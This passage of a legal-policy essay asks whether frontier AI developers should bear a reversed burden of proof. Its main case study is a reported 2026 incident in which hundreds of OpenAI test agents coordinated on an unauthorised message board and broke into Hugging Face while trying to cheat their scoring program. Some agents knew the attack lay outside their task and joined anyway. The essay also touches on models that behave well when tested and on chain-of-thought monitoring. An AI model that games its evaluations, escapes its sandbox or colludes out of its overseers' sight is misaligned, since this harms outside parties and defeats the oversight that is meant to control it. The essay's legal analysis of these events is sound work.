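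When the regulator is slow, a company that needs a license has to wait, whereas a company that doesn't need one may release its model unless an official blocks it in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that one plan for assessing models before release would bind developers only in proportion to the agency's capacity, and that the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also suggested that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. Close supervision is more realistic for so few firms than for hundreds of thousands of factories and building sites.

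### Would a duty to prove safety be a ban?

Since at least 2023, some AI safety advocates have argued that developers should have to provide evidence that their models are safe, rather than leaving outside evaluators to find evidence of danger. An evaluation team with a few weeks and limited access may find nothing because the model is safe or because the team missed something. Under the advocates' rule, the company would bear the consequences of that uncertainty, as a drug company does when its trial results are unclear.

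Critics answer that nobody knows what a proof of safety for a large model would look like. Tests can cover only some of the situations a model will meet, and a deceptive model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested. If no developer can meet the standard, requiring proof amounts to an undeclared ban on AI development.

The criticism that reversing the burden of proof amounts to a ban is correct if developers must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a model can do no serious harm, a standard that no car or medicine could meet either. It is less convincing if developers must show that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is roughly what signatories of the EU's code undertake to explain. That rule would still stop releases when the evidence was poor, but developers could satisfy it by limiting who may use the model, collecting better evidence or making a less capable model,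 none of which would lift a ban. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a bill that would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, so legislators who want a ban can propose one openly.

A regulator can also be too cautious. When it wrongly refuses a medicine, patients go without treatment and usually never learn what they missed, while a harmful drug it approved makes the news. An AI regulator would have the same reason to refuse too often. This is a good argument for choosing the standard carefully and letting developers appeal, but it applies to every approval system, including the ones for aircraft and drugs, which few people want to abolish.

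A burden of proof at trial is much less open to the objection that it is impossible to meet. A company pleading due diligence has to prove only that it took proper care, so it may succeed even if its model did severe damage. It can show which tests it ran, how it responded to the results and who approved the release.

Nobody has settled how much care a frontier developer must take. A factory operator has long-established codes, while a frontier developer has the EU's code and other developers' published frameworks. These are recent, and companies may still disagree about whether a model with a particular test result is fit for release. Delaying a release is also a precaution, so a court applying the British standard might have to decide whether a three-month delay would have been grossly disproportionate to a small chance of a disaster. No established code explains how to make that judgment.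 A developer could therefore document everything it did and still not know whether a court would acquit it.

### Developers who started before the rules

Davies ran his yard under an Act that had been in force since 1974, but SB 53 and the EU's duties had not been written when OpenAI and Anthropic were founded. If acceptance depends on knowing the terms in advance, these companies do not seem to have accepted any.

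Cory's test requires somewhat less, only that an activity be dangerous enough for a reasonable person to expect regulation. Frontier developers expected it unusually clearly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing the most powerful models, whereas Lambert had no reason to expect that she had to register with the Los Angeles police.

The company had not asked for a reversed burden of proof at criminal trials, however, and governments then disagreed about regulation. According to CSIS, the federal government came to oppose the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI because it feared overregulation. Nobody promised developers that they would stay free of regulation, so they cannot make the claim that Monsanto could make about data it submitted under a guarantee of secrecy. But in 2025 a company could reasonably have expected either strict federal rules or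 almost none.

Voluntary commitments have filled part of the gap. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. These companies agreed to stated terms, which no defendant in the English safety cases had done. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In September, a group of organisations including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had told the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The agreement carries no penalties, so it cannot show that the companies accepted conviction if they failed to prove they had taken care.

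The best reply to the objection about early entry is that a company makes a new choice with each model. A company that began in 2015 still has to decide in 2027 whether to start another training run, and by then it can read the rules. Several legislators have drafted laws on this basis. SB 53 requires a new report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. The AIDA amendments would have treated a changed general-purpose system as a distinct system if the change created different risks or could weaken its safeguards, and would have given existing systems extra time to comply. The EU gave models already on the market in August 2025 two more years to comply.

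The reply works better for AI than for pesticides, which take so long to develop that the law can change halfway through a project. A frontier model usually takes months, so a developer that dislikes a new rule can decline to train the next one without losing a decade's work. It may already have signed long contracts for chips and electricity, but it can use the hardware to run its existing models or sell the capacity.

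But almost any business makes new choices all the time. A factory owner decides every morning to open the gates, and the Hornes had a new crop of raisins to sell each year, yet the Supreme Court did not treat selling it as acceptance of the rules. If staying in business counts as accepting every new rule, a business can object to one only by closing. Starting a training run is a bigger and more deliberate decision than opening the gates, so it is better evidence that the developer knew the current rules. But whether a rule is fair depends only partly on what the developer knew.

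A developer's choice about whether to start another training run also has no bearing on models already in use. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't withdraw one after publishing the weights (the numbers that make the model work) for anyone to download. If a legislature then reversed the burden of proof for harm done by that model, the developer would have no way to avoid that burden. It might also have thrown away records that no law had required it to keep. A fair law would apply a reversed burden only to models whose training began after the law passed, and would specify in advance which records to keep. The changes to FRONTIER between July and December show how easily a rule could change while a model was still in training.

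Rules that depend on the company rather than the model would make it clearer when a developer enters the regulated field, but they would weaken this reply. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies according to features such as their spending on AI research and development. A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model trained with less compute, and a rule about releases can miss what a company does with a model internally. A rule based on spending would cover the company's conduct as a whole, and its finance director could tell when the rule was about to apply.

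Such a rule would give newcomers excellent notice, because they could read the law, look at their budgets and decide whether to cross the spending threshold. But the existing frontier developers would already be over the threshold when the law took effect, and starting another model would not count as entering the field again. They could leave the field only by cutting their spending until they were no longer frontier developers.

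## Did frontier developers choose, and who gains and bears the risk?

Step 1 of the licensing rationale depends on whether a company could have stayed out of frontier AI development, although leaving is hard once rivals would carry on without it. The founders of the frontier AI companies had many alternatives, even if Davies had few alternatives to his trade.

### Why the companies say they build

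OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that meant to develop AI for everyone's benefit without needing to make money from it. In its 2018 charter, it said it would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project cared about safety and came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI evidently regards carrying on as optional, since it set a condition for stopping.

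Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, a decision he discussed in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. In October 2026 the founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic has long described building a technology it considers dangerous as a bet. It argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others.

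Anyone who makes this argument concedes step 1, because people who compare entering with staying out and decide to enter have made a choice, and probably a more considered one than most factory owners make. They may also have chosen well. A bomb disposal firm might take a job because a worse firm would otherwise get it, and the public might be grateful, but the firm would still have to handle the bomb carefully.

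The companies have also described the dangers in public, which no factory owner in the British cases did before going into business. In 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as the law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that act on their own. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

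The few companies developing frontier AI chose to do so deliberately, and each has spent heavily on it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, counts only a handful of companies at the frontier and puts their combined spending, with that of their cloud computing partners, at hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The competition objection

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, Semafor reported. But it did not offer to pause alone. According to Quartz (2026), the company argued that a pause by one lab would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would require several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other.

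The next month, employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, and its signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). By early August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). OpenAI itself supported the idea, saying that the world might one day "need to pace the rate of AI advancement" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, said more bluntly that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

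Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. This explains why the labs race, but it also assumes that each could do otherwise. A lab that slows down alone loses customers and probably some of its best researchers. The passenger on Hume's ship was in a much worse position, because he had to choose between staying aboard and drowning.

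Critics of the statement complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). That is a fair criticism of each company individually, but less fair of the companies together, because an agreement between competitors to hold back might break antitrust law. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) suggests that exemptions may be needed. Asking for a law that binds everyone doesn't reliably work either. Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

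Courts have been unsympathetic to factory owners in a similar position. In *R v F Howe & Son* (1999), after an electric shock killed a young worker at a small engineering firm, the English Court of Appeal held that a company's size and financial strength do not affect how much care it must take. The court reduced the fine because the firm had little money, but said that running a risk to save money makes an offence worse. In an American civil case, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners responsible because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

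The general defence of necessity would not help either. In the Canadian case *Perka* (1984), Dickson, who also wrote *Sault Ste. Marie*, confined it to people who face imminent peril and have no reasonable legal way out. A company losing ground to a competitor has a legal way out because it can do less of the dangerous work.

Competition has been more successful as an argument for changing the law. Karl Marx records in *Capital* that in 1863 twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, petitioned for legislation on child labour because competition prevented them from limiting children's hours voluntarily. Parliament extended the factory laws to potteries the following year. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" are asking for something similar. Competition justified binding every pottery at once, but it would hardly have excused a pottery that broke the new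 law.

A better version of the objection is that a careful AI developer might have a duty to stay at the frontier. When a factory with unguarded presses closes, at least those presses stop injuring people. If a careful developer leaves, however, its customers and researchers may go to a careless one, and the public may be in more danger than before. If the developer does have a duty to stay, it would be strange to say that it accepted a burden of proof by doing its duty.

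But this version only works if the developer is more careful than the companies that would replace it. A company that justifies its presence at the frontier by its care has little ground to object when a court asks for evidence of that care. Anthropic's reason for entering is therefore a stronger reason to require such evidence than Davies's was, since he never claimed that his plant hire firm protected the public from less careful ones. Anthropic's reason does not settle what should happen when the evidence leaves a jury unsure.

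The objection would fully succeed if the government made the decision. Anthropic's prospectus mentions possible nationalisation. Unlike Davies, a company that the state ordered to train a model could say that it never chose the work.

### Gain without a steady profit

Step 3 of the rationale requires that the defendant gains from the activity. Anthropic's accounts for 2026, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), show why "gains" needs defining.

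| Anthropic | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The company blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts. The adjusted margin stayed positive because it leaves out share-based pay and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Its net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

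If the rationale required a profit, it would have covered Anthropic in the spring but not in the summer, although the company did the same work throughout. A profit requirement would also favour badly run businesses. Farwell thought that the butcher, not the public, should bear the risk of bad meat. His reasoning does not depend on whether the shop made money that year, only on the butcher having exposed customers to a danger in the hope of benefiting. Tuckey's phrase "probably for gain" also describes a purpose.

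Anthropic clearly has that purpose. It has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or roughly thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. No company makes such commitments without expecting a large return. According to Quartz, Amodei wrote in January that the "trap" is the trillions of dollars at stake in AI. The temptation of that much money helps explain why companies keep competing, but courts do not usually treat the size of the reward as an excuse.

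Some of the gains are not financial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as leaving the founders largely in charge indefinitely through a special class of share. People who believe they are building the most important technology in history may value control of it more than a dividend.

Perhaps the rationale doesn't even require the pursuit of gain. If OpenAI had remained a pure charity and trained the same models, it would have endangered the same people. The trustees of the Science Museum had to meet their safety duties even though they made no profit. Gain does make a penalty easier to bear. Canada's lapsed AI bill would have allowed a fine of up to 3% of global revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic if its revenue continued at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September,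 so such a fine may well hurt it less than Davies's fine and costs hurt him.

### People who took no part

A factory press mostly endangers its operator, who took the job, draws a wage and can see the machine. Neighbours are in a worse position, because a leak or explosion can reach them although they get nothing from the factory. But they at least live under the same government as its owner and can vote for stricter rules.

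Frontier AI could harm people with no such connection to the developer. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a company that asks its model to write a computer worm as a test. The worm escapes, spreads to millions of machines around the world and destroys property. A hospital in Kenya might lose its records even though nobody there had ever used the model or could have voted on the rules in California.

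People considering Anthropic's shares will be much better informed. The prospectus covers risks to their investment in 93 of its 335 pages, and they can decide not to buy. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus to cover them. That document would be useful, but members of the public who disliked what they read could not opt out as an investor can.

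The victims of an AI catastrophe also could not rely on compensation. Anthropic warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one. A factory owner can usually insure against injuring a worker, so the worker gets some compensation, but the victims of the worst AI accidents would bear most of the loss themselves.

Fletcher's distinction between risks that people impose on each other and risks that run only one way fits frontier AI better than it fits a factory. Developers endanger each other, like the two pilots in his example who fly near each other. To almost everyone else, they are more like a pilot whose plane crashes into a house. In the worst case the developers would die too, but they had a say in taking the risk.

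### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Legal scholars have drawn on this imbalance mainly to argue about compensation. Under strict liability in civil law, people must pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. Canada's strict liability offences are milder because they allow a defence of due diligence. American courts apply civil strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

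Weil wants courts to add frontier AI to the list. He points out that if he runs someone over in his SUV, a court applying ordinary negligence law will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would look at the tests OpenAI ran before a release, but probably not at whether it should have trained such a model at all. Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm resulting from the decision to train the model, so Weil's argument resembles step 1 more closely than most arguments about AI law do.

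The worst harms are a problem for Weil's proposal, because a bankrupt company cannot pay and the courts may no longer work. He would therefore add punitive damages in cases that could easily have been much worse. Suppose an AI system deceives a hundred people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million on top of compensation. Weil accepts that this would only work if near misses were much more common than catastrophes. Current law also usually requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages.

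Van der Merwe and colleagues list what courts consider when deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous: how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society, and whether it is unusual. Frontier AI development might qualify, partly because so few firms do it. But courts rarely add new activities to this category, and they usually refuse to impose strict liability on the maker of a dangerous object after the maker has sold it. After OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that some risk to digital infrastructure remains whatever precautions a company takes. He conceded that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage, whereas the reported harm was mostly stolen data.

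Ramakrishnan makes the main opposing argument, that the public gains from AI too. Suppose releasing a model would create $10 billion of benefits, of which the developer captures $2 billion, and $3 billion of expected harm. Society would be $7 billion better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion, so would not release it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes account of benefits to others.

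Weil replies that benefits to some people do not justify leaving others to bear the harm. If the public wants more AI than developers would supply, the government can subsidise the useful kinds. In the example, a subsidy of a little over $1 billion would make the release worthwhile, and the victims would still receive compensation. This reply seems right about fairness, though it assumes that a government can tell which releases deserve the money.

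The reply about public benefit is an even weaker objection to the licensing rationale. Factories make bandages and car parts, but that doesn't excuse them from guarding their machines. The benefit is a good reason not to demand absurdly expensive precautions, and a court can consider it when deciding how much care was reasonable. The public would also lose out if convicting careful developers discouraged others from doing useful work.

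Several writers want something less sweeping. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours capped strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes blanket strict liability for AI harms. Ramakrishnan would make it easier for victims to sue under negligence law. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime, a victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. The jury could then infer carelessness but would not have to, and the developer would not have to prove it had been careful.

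Ramakrishnan also worries that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate dangers, since a victim's lawyers could use the findings against them. A reverse onus would weaken this incentive somewhat, because a developer that had run no tests would have nothing to show the court. But developers would still have a reason not to look for problems they did not know how to fix.

Weil thinks strict liability is necessary because a developer may follow every known good practice and still cause a disaster. A due diligence defence would let that developer off, whoever had to prove diligence. His argument therefore supports making careful developers compensate their victims, but it does not support a reverse onus, which allows a developer to be convicted because it cannot prove that it was careful.

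*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the idea to criminal law. By analogy with chemical manufacturers whose products reach the water supply, it considers making it an offence to create AI agents that cause systemic risks, without requiring proof of intent or negligence. It explains this on the grounds that the developers failed to put proper safeguards in place, which is an accusation of carelessness. But it notes that users can still get around safeguards after more than twenty years of research, and that developers may already be trying to do better. A developer that had used the best safeguards anyone knew how to build could therefore still be convicted.

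### Developers who fit less well

The argument that developers choose their work and gain from it is strongest for companies like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. University researchers also choose their work, but they rarely sell what they build and could seldom pay a large fine. A law aimed at frontier developers would affect few of them. Ramakrishnan cites an estimate that industry produced over 90% of the notable frontier models of 2025, and hardly any university could afford the computing power that brings a developer under California's law.

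Small firms that adapt a released model raise a more common problem. A ten-person company that trains an existing model further to answer questions about tax law chose its business and hopes to profit, but it did not choose how the original developer trained the model and may know little about that training. If the model had a hidden flaw, the company could show how it had tested its own changes but little else. A reverse onus might be tolerable if it covered only those changes. It would be easier to justify for a firm that had deliberately removed a model's safeguards, because that firm would have created the danger itself.

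Small developers have also worried about civil liability. Kevin Frazier, whom Weil answers in *The case for AI liability* (2025), fears that differing state rules would put them at a disadvantage. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that lawsuits could bring the software industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt", and notes that the standard of care for software is hard to define. A large company can hire lawyers to work that out, but a start-up that bore the burden of proof might give up.

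Companies that publish a model's weights meet step 1 fully, since nothing forces them to publish. They gain less directly, because anyone can use the model without paying them. They also give up control, but knowingly and all at once. In *Sault Ste. Marie*, Dickson thought a large corporation probably remains responsible for industrial waste it hands to an inexperienced contractor, which suggests that giving up control should not excuse these companies.

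But developers shouldn't be responsible for every harm they contribute to. If terrorists used a modified version of one of Meta's open models to build a biological weapon, Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable. But suppose Chinese labs learn from the model and begin to catch up, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next model hurts someone. Meta would have contributed to the danger, but Weil thinks it could not plausibly be liable. Making Meta prove that it had taken care to avoid that harm would be as unreasonable as holding it liable.

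The rationale fits some directors better than others. It fits a founder who knows the dangers and still controls the company about as well as it fits the company itself. An outside director who joined last year had no part in the decision to enter the field, and may have joined to make the company more cautious. A law that made both of them prove their diligence would be harder on the outside director, who has less power over the company and fewer records of its earlier decisions.

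Engineers have chosen more freely than most factory workers, because people who can train a frontier model can easily find other well-paid work. Many own shares, and over a thousand have said publicly that the work may need to slow down. But engineers can only choose whether to take part, not whether the company trains or releases the model. Section 40 likewise mostly does not apply to factory employees.

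## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face with the burden on the developer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, although nobody had told the agents to do so. OpenAI had chosen to run the tests and controlled nearly everything about them except what the agents did. The incident therefore shows how far the idea of control in step 3 applies to a frontier developer, and whether it helps to justify step 5.

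### What happened

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used weaker safeguards than in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

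Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and apparently hoped to learn enough about the scoring program to cheat it, but the program did not make the check they were trying to get around, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents refused to take part, while others recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

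Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot".

Two of the investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, but the agreed scope of their work did not include the effectiveness of its safeguards. Public information about OpenAI's precautions therefore comes mostly from the company itself and from the state that is suing it.

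### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about its precautions.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

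This is a civil case, so nobody risks a conviction. Under California's general rules of evidence, the state must prove the facts its claims depend on, but it normally only has to show that they are more likely true than not. Bonta still used the language of acceptance. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that those who create and operate these machines "need to accept the responsibility for their actions". His statement fits step 4, but the case does not meet step 5 because his own office carries the burden of proof.

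OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Some campaign groups agree that the problem is wider but draw a different conclusion. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. A widespread problem can mean that nobody knows how to prevent it or that a whole industry is careless, and a court can only tell which by looking at particular precautions.

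California Attorney General Bonta's office also complains that it cannot get the evidence. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general. If the state is right, the argument from the defendant's knowledge is much stronger here than it was for Davies's digger.

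### A hypothetical trial

Suppose a statute required anyone who trains or tests a frontier model to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the work does not expose other people's computer systems to the risk of a break-in. Like section 40, it would require the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Suppose too that a developer is tried under this statute on facts like those in OpenAI's reports, and faces a fine.

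The prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the developer was testing a frontier model, and so owed the duty, and that the tests exposed others to the risk. It could probably prove both quickly. Lord Hope held in *Chargot* that an accident can itself be evidence of the risk, and a court would surely treat a break-in that lasted two and a half days the same way.

For each further precaution, the developer must then show that the cost was probably grossly disproportionate to the risk. Most of the trial would be about three precautions from the public record.

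One is stopping the tests. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security alert led OpenAI staff to agents misusing the company's internal network during an ExploitGym run. OpenAI's technical report says on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Another team had seen similar activity in late May. After an outage in early July, the company fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for its response had not understood how the agents were communicating.

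The prosecution would say that a longer pause would only have delayed an internal experiment. The developer would answer that in June its staff knew of no harm to any outsider and had to decide without knowing what would happen next. OpenAI's own wording might weaken that answer. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's summary, published the same day, says they "should have". The developer could use the report's wording to argue that the need for an earlier response was clear only in hindsight, but the summary comes close to admitting that such a response was reasonably practicable.

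The next precaution is monitoring. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The prosecution would point out that OpenAI already used such software on most of its internal coding work, so extending it to these tests would have required little more than computing time.

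The developer would reply that the estimate applies to the system it used in August, which may have benefited from hindsight, and that the July version might have missed the signs. It could add that an alert alone does not stop anything, as the June alert had shown. That might be true, but by saying so the developer would remind the jury that its staff had received a warning and let the run continue.

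The third precaution is stricter isolation. After the incident OpenAI put much tighter limits on what its riskiest tests could connect to, and the prosecution would ask why it had not done so before. The developer would answer that the agents needed to install software to do the exercises, that it had tested the isolation, and that nobody had known about the weaknesses. It could also show that the new limits took a lot of engineering work and delayed its research. Taking a precaution after an accident does not prove that it was reasonable to expect it earlier, and American courts generally refuse to hear evidence of later repairs as proof of negligence. Whether the work and delay would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk depends on how likely a break-in looked in June, and experts could honestly disagree about that.

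### When the jury is unsure

On these facts the burden of proof may not matter much. A jury could well be sure that the developer should have run the monitoring it already had, and failing to take one practicable precaution is enough to convict.

The reversed burden matters more for a developer that took greater care. Suppose it had monitored every agent and stopped the tests at the first alert, but the agents broke into another company before anyone could react. The only dispute is whether stricter isolation was reasonably practicable. After hearing experts from both sides, the jury thinks it 60% likely that it was. That is enough to convict if the developer bears the legal burden, but not if it bears only an evidential one.

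The developer chose to run the evaluation. It picked the model, the exercises and the date, left out safeguards knowing what they were for, and could have postponed the evaluation without disappointing a customer. That choice was much more specific than Davies's decision to go into plant hire, and it is a good reason why the developer, not Hugging Face, should have to explain what happened. But the jury is unsure whether the benefits of stricter isolation outweighed its drawbacks, and the choice to run the test doesn't resolve that doubt, because a careful developer would have run it too.

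The test was also partly a precaution, because OpenAI uses such tests to work out which safeguards a model needs before its release. Developers should run these tests where a failure can't harm outsiders, but releasing a model untested could also put outsiders at risk. If a developer risks conviction whenever a test goes wrong and the evidence is unclear, it has a reason to run fewer tests, or gentler ones that reveal less.

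The developer's control of the records is a better reason for a legal burden. A developer that only had to raise the issue could produce the documents that helped it and leave gaps elsewhere, and the gaps would make an acquittal more likely. Under a legal burden, the gaps would count against it. Wijk and colleagues needed about 1,300 transcripts, interviews with nine researchers and some $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to reconstruct a few days of the agents' behaviour. A prosecutor without that cooperation might not be able to reconstruct as much.

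This reason does not depend on choice, though. It also fails in the 60% case if the developer has handed over everything and the experts still disagree, because a conviction would not punish the developer for hiding anything.

### Control without prediction

A frontier developer decides what to train, test and connect, and in its own tests it can shut everything down, whereas Davies could not switch off his driver. But the developer cannot fully predict what a model will do. A factory operator can usually predict what its machines will do, since a press closes when someone pushes the pedal and the manual describes the danger to hands. By contrast, after reading the same message board, some agents decided that the hacking was unethical and left, while others joined in.

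OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for cheating, which can make a model more likely to cheat again. Its later experiments showed that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they were given the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. So the company could greatly change how often its agents misbehaved, even though it could not predict what any one of them would do. Similarly, employers can reduce accidents through training and supervision, but Kirk could not have predicted that his experienced farm manager would leave the road.

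The developer, unlike a factory operator, also has no long-established code to show the jury. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The industry evidently had no reliable routine that OpenAI could have followed. The closest thing to a code was OpenAI's own practice elsewhere, which is why the missing monitoring would look so bad at trial.

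The burden therefore seems unfair. To prove that no further precaution was practicable, a developer has to consider everything that might have gone wrong, whereas a prosecutor can wait for the accident and then name the precaution that would have prevented it. Even specialists did not expect the break-in. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it "an absolutely wild incident". OpenAI's technical report describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". If a careful developer can meet the burden only when it has the luck to foresee the right danger, the verdict is a poor measure of how careful it was.

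The opposite inference is that people who start something they cannot predict should bear the burden for that reason. The California Attorney General's Office reasons this way about responsibility, if not about proof. It says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Both claims can be true, just as a zookeeper can know that a tiger may try to escape without being able to predict when or where. A developer that knows its agents are unpredictable can likewise choose precautions that do not depend on guessing what they will do, such as isolation, monitoring and a quick way to stop them.

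This seems right as an argument about how much care a developer owes. It may even mean that a developer should not run a test until it can contain a model that misbehaves in a way nobody has foreseen. But it is a weaker argument about proof, because Tuckey had in mind defendants who understood their technology better than anyone else, and a developer that cannot say what its model will do has less of that advantage. The developer does know what it connected, which monitors it ran and who let the tests continue, so a court can reasonably expect it to bring evidence on those points. It is harder to justify convicting the developer on the ground that nobody, including the developer, can settle whether a further precaution would have been worth taking.

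The Australian rule from *Kirk* would make the burden fairer. If the prosecutor had to name the missing precautions in the charge, the developer would have to answer for monitoring, isolation and stopping the run, but not for everything an expert might think of later. The complaint about surprise will also weaken, because after July 2026 no frontier developer can plausibly claim not to know that agents may leave a test and attack a third party. An identical break-in in 2027 would therefore be much harder to defend.

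### Developers' tests and customers' use

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working only for OpenAI, which chose their tasks and safeguards and held the records. Hugging Face had no say in any of this.

A developer shares control of a released model with its customers. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to collect its competitors' prices, and the agent breaks into a competitor's server. The retailer chose the task and connected the agent to the internet. It may also have turned off the developer's recommended setting, in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. The developer could still be at fault for training a model that was prone to break in. But if a court followed Justice Martin's approach in *Greater Sudbury*, the developer would have to prove its lack of control as part of its defence, and only the retailer might have the records needed to prove it.

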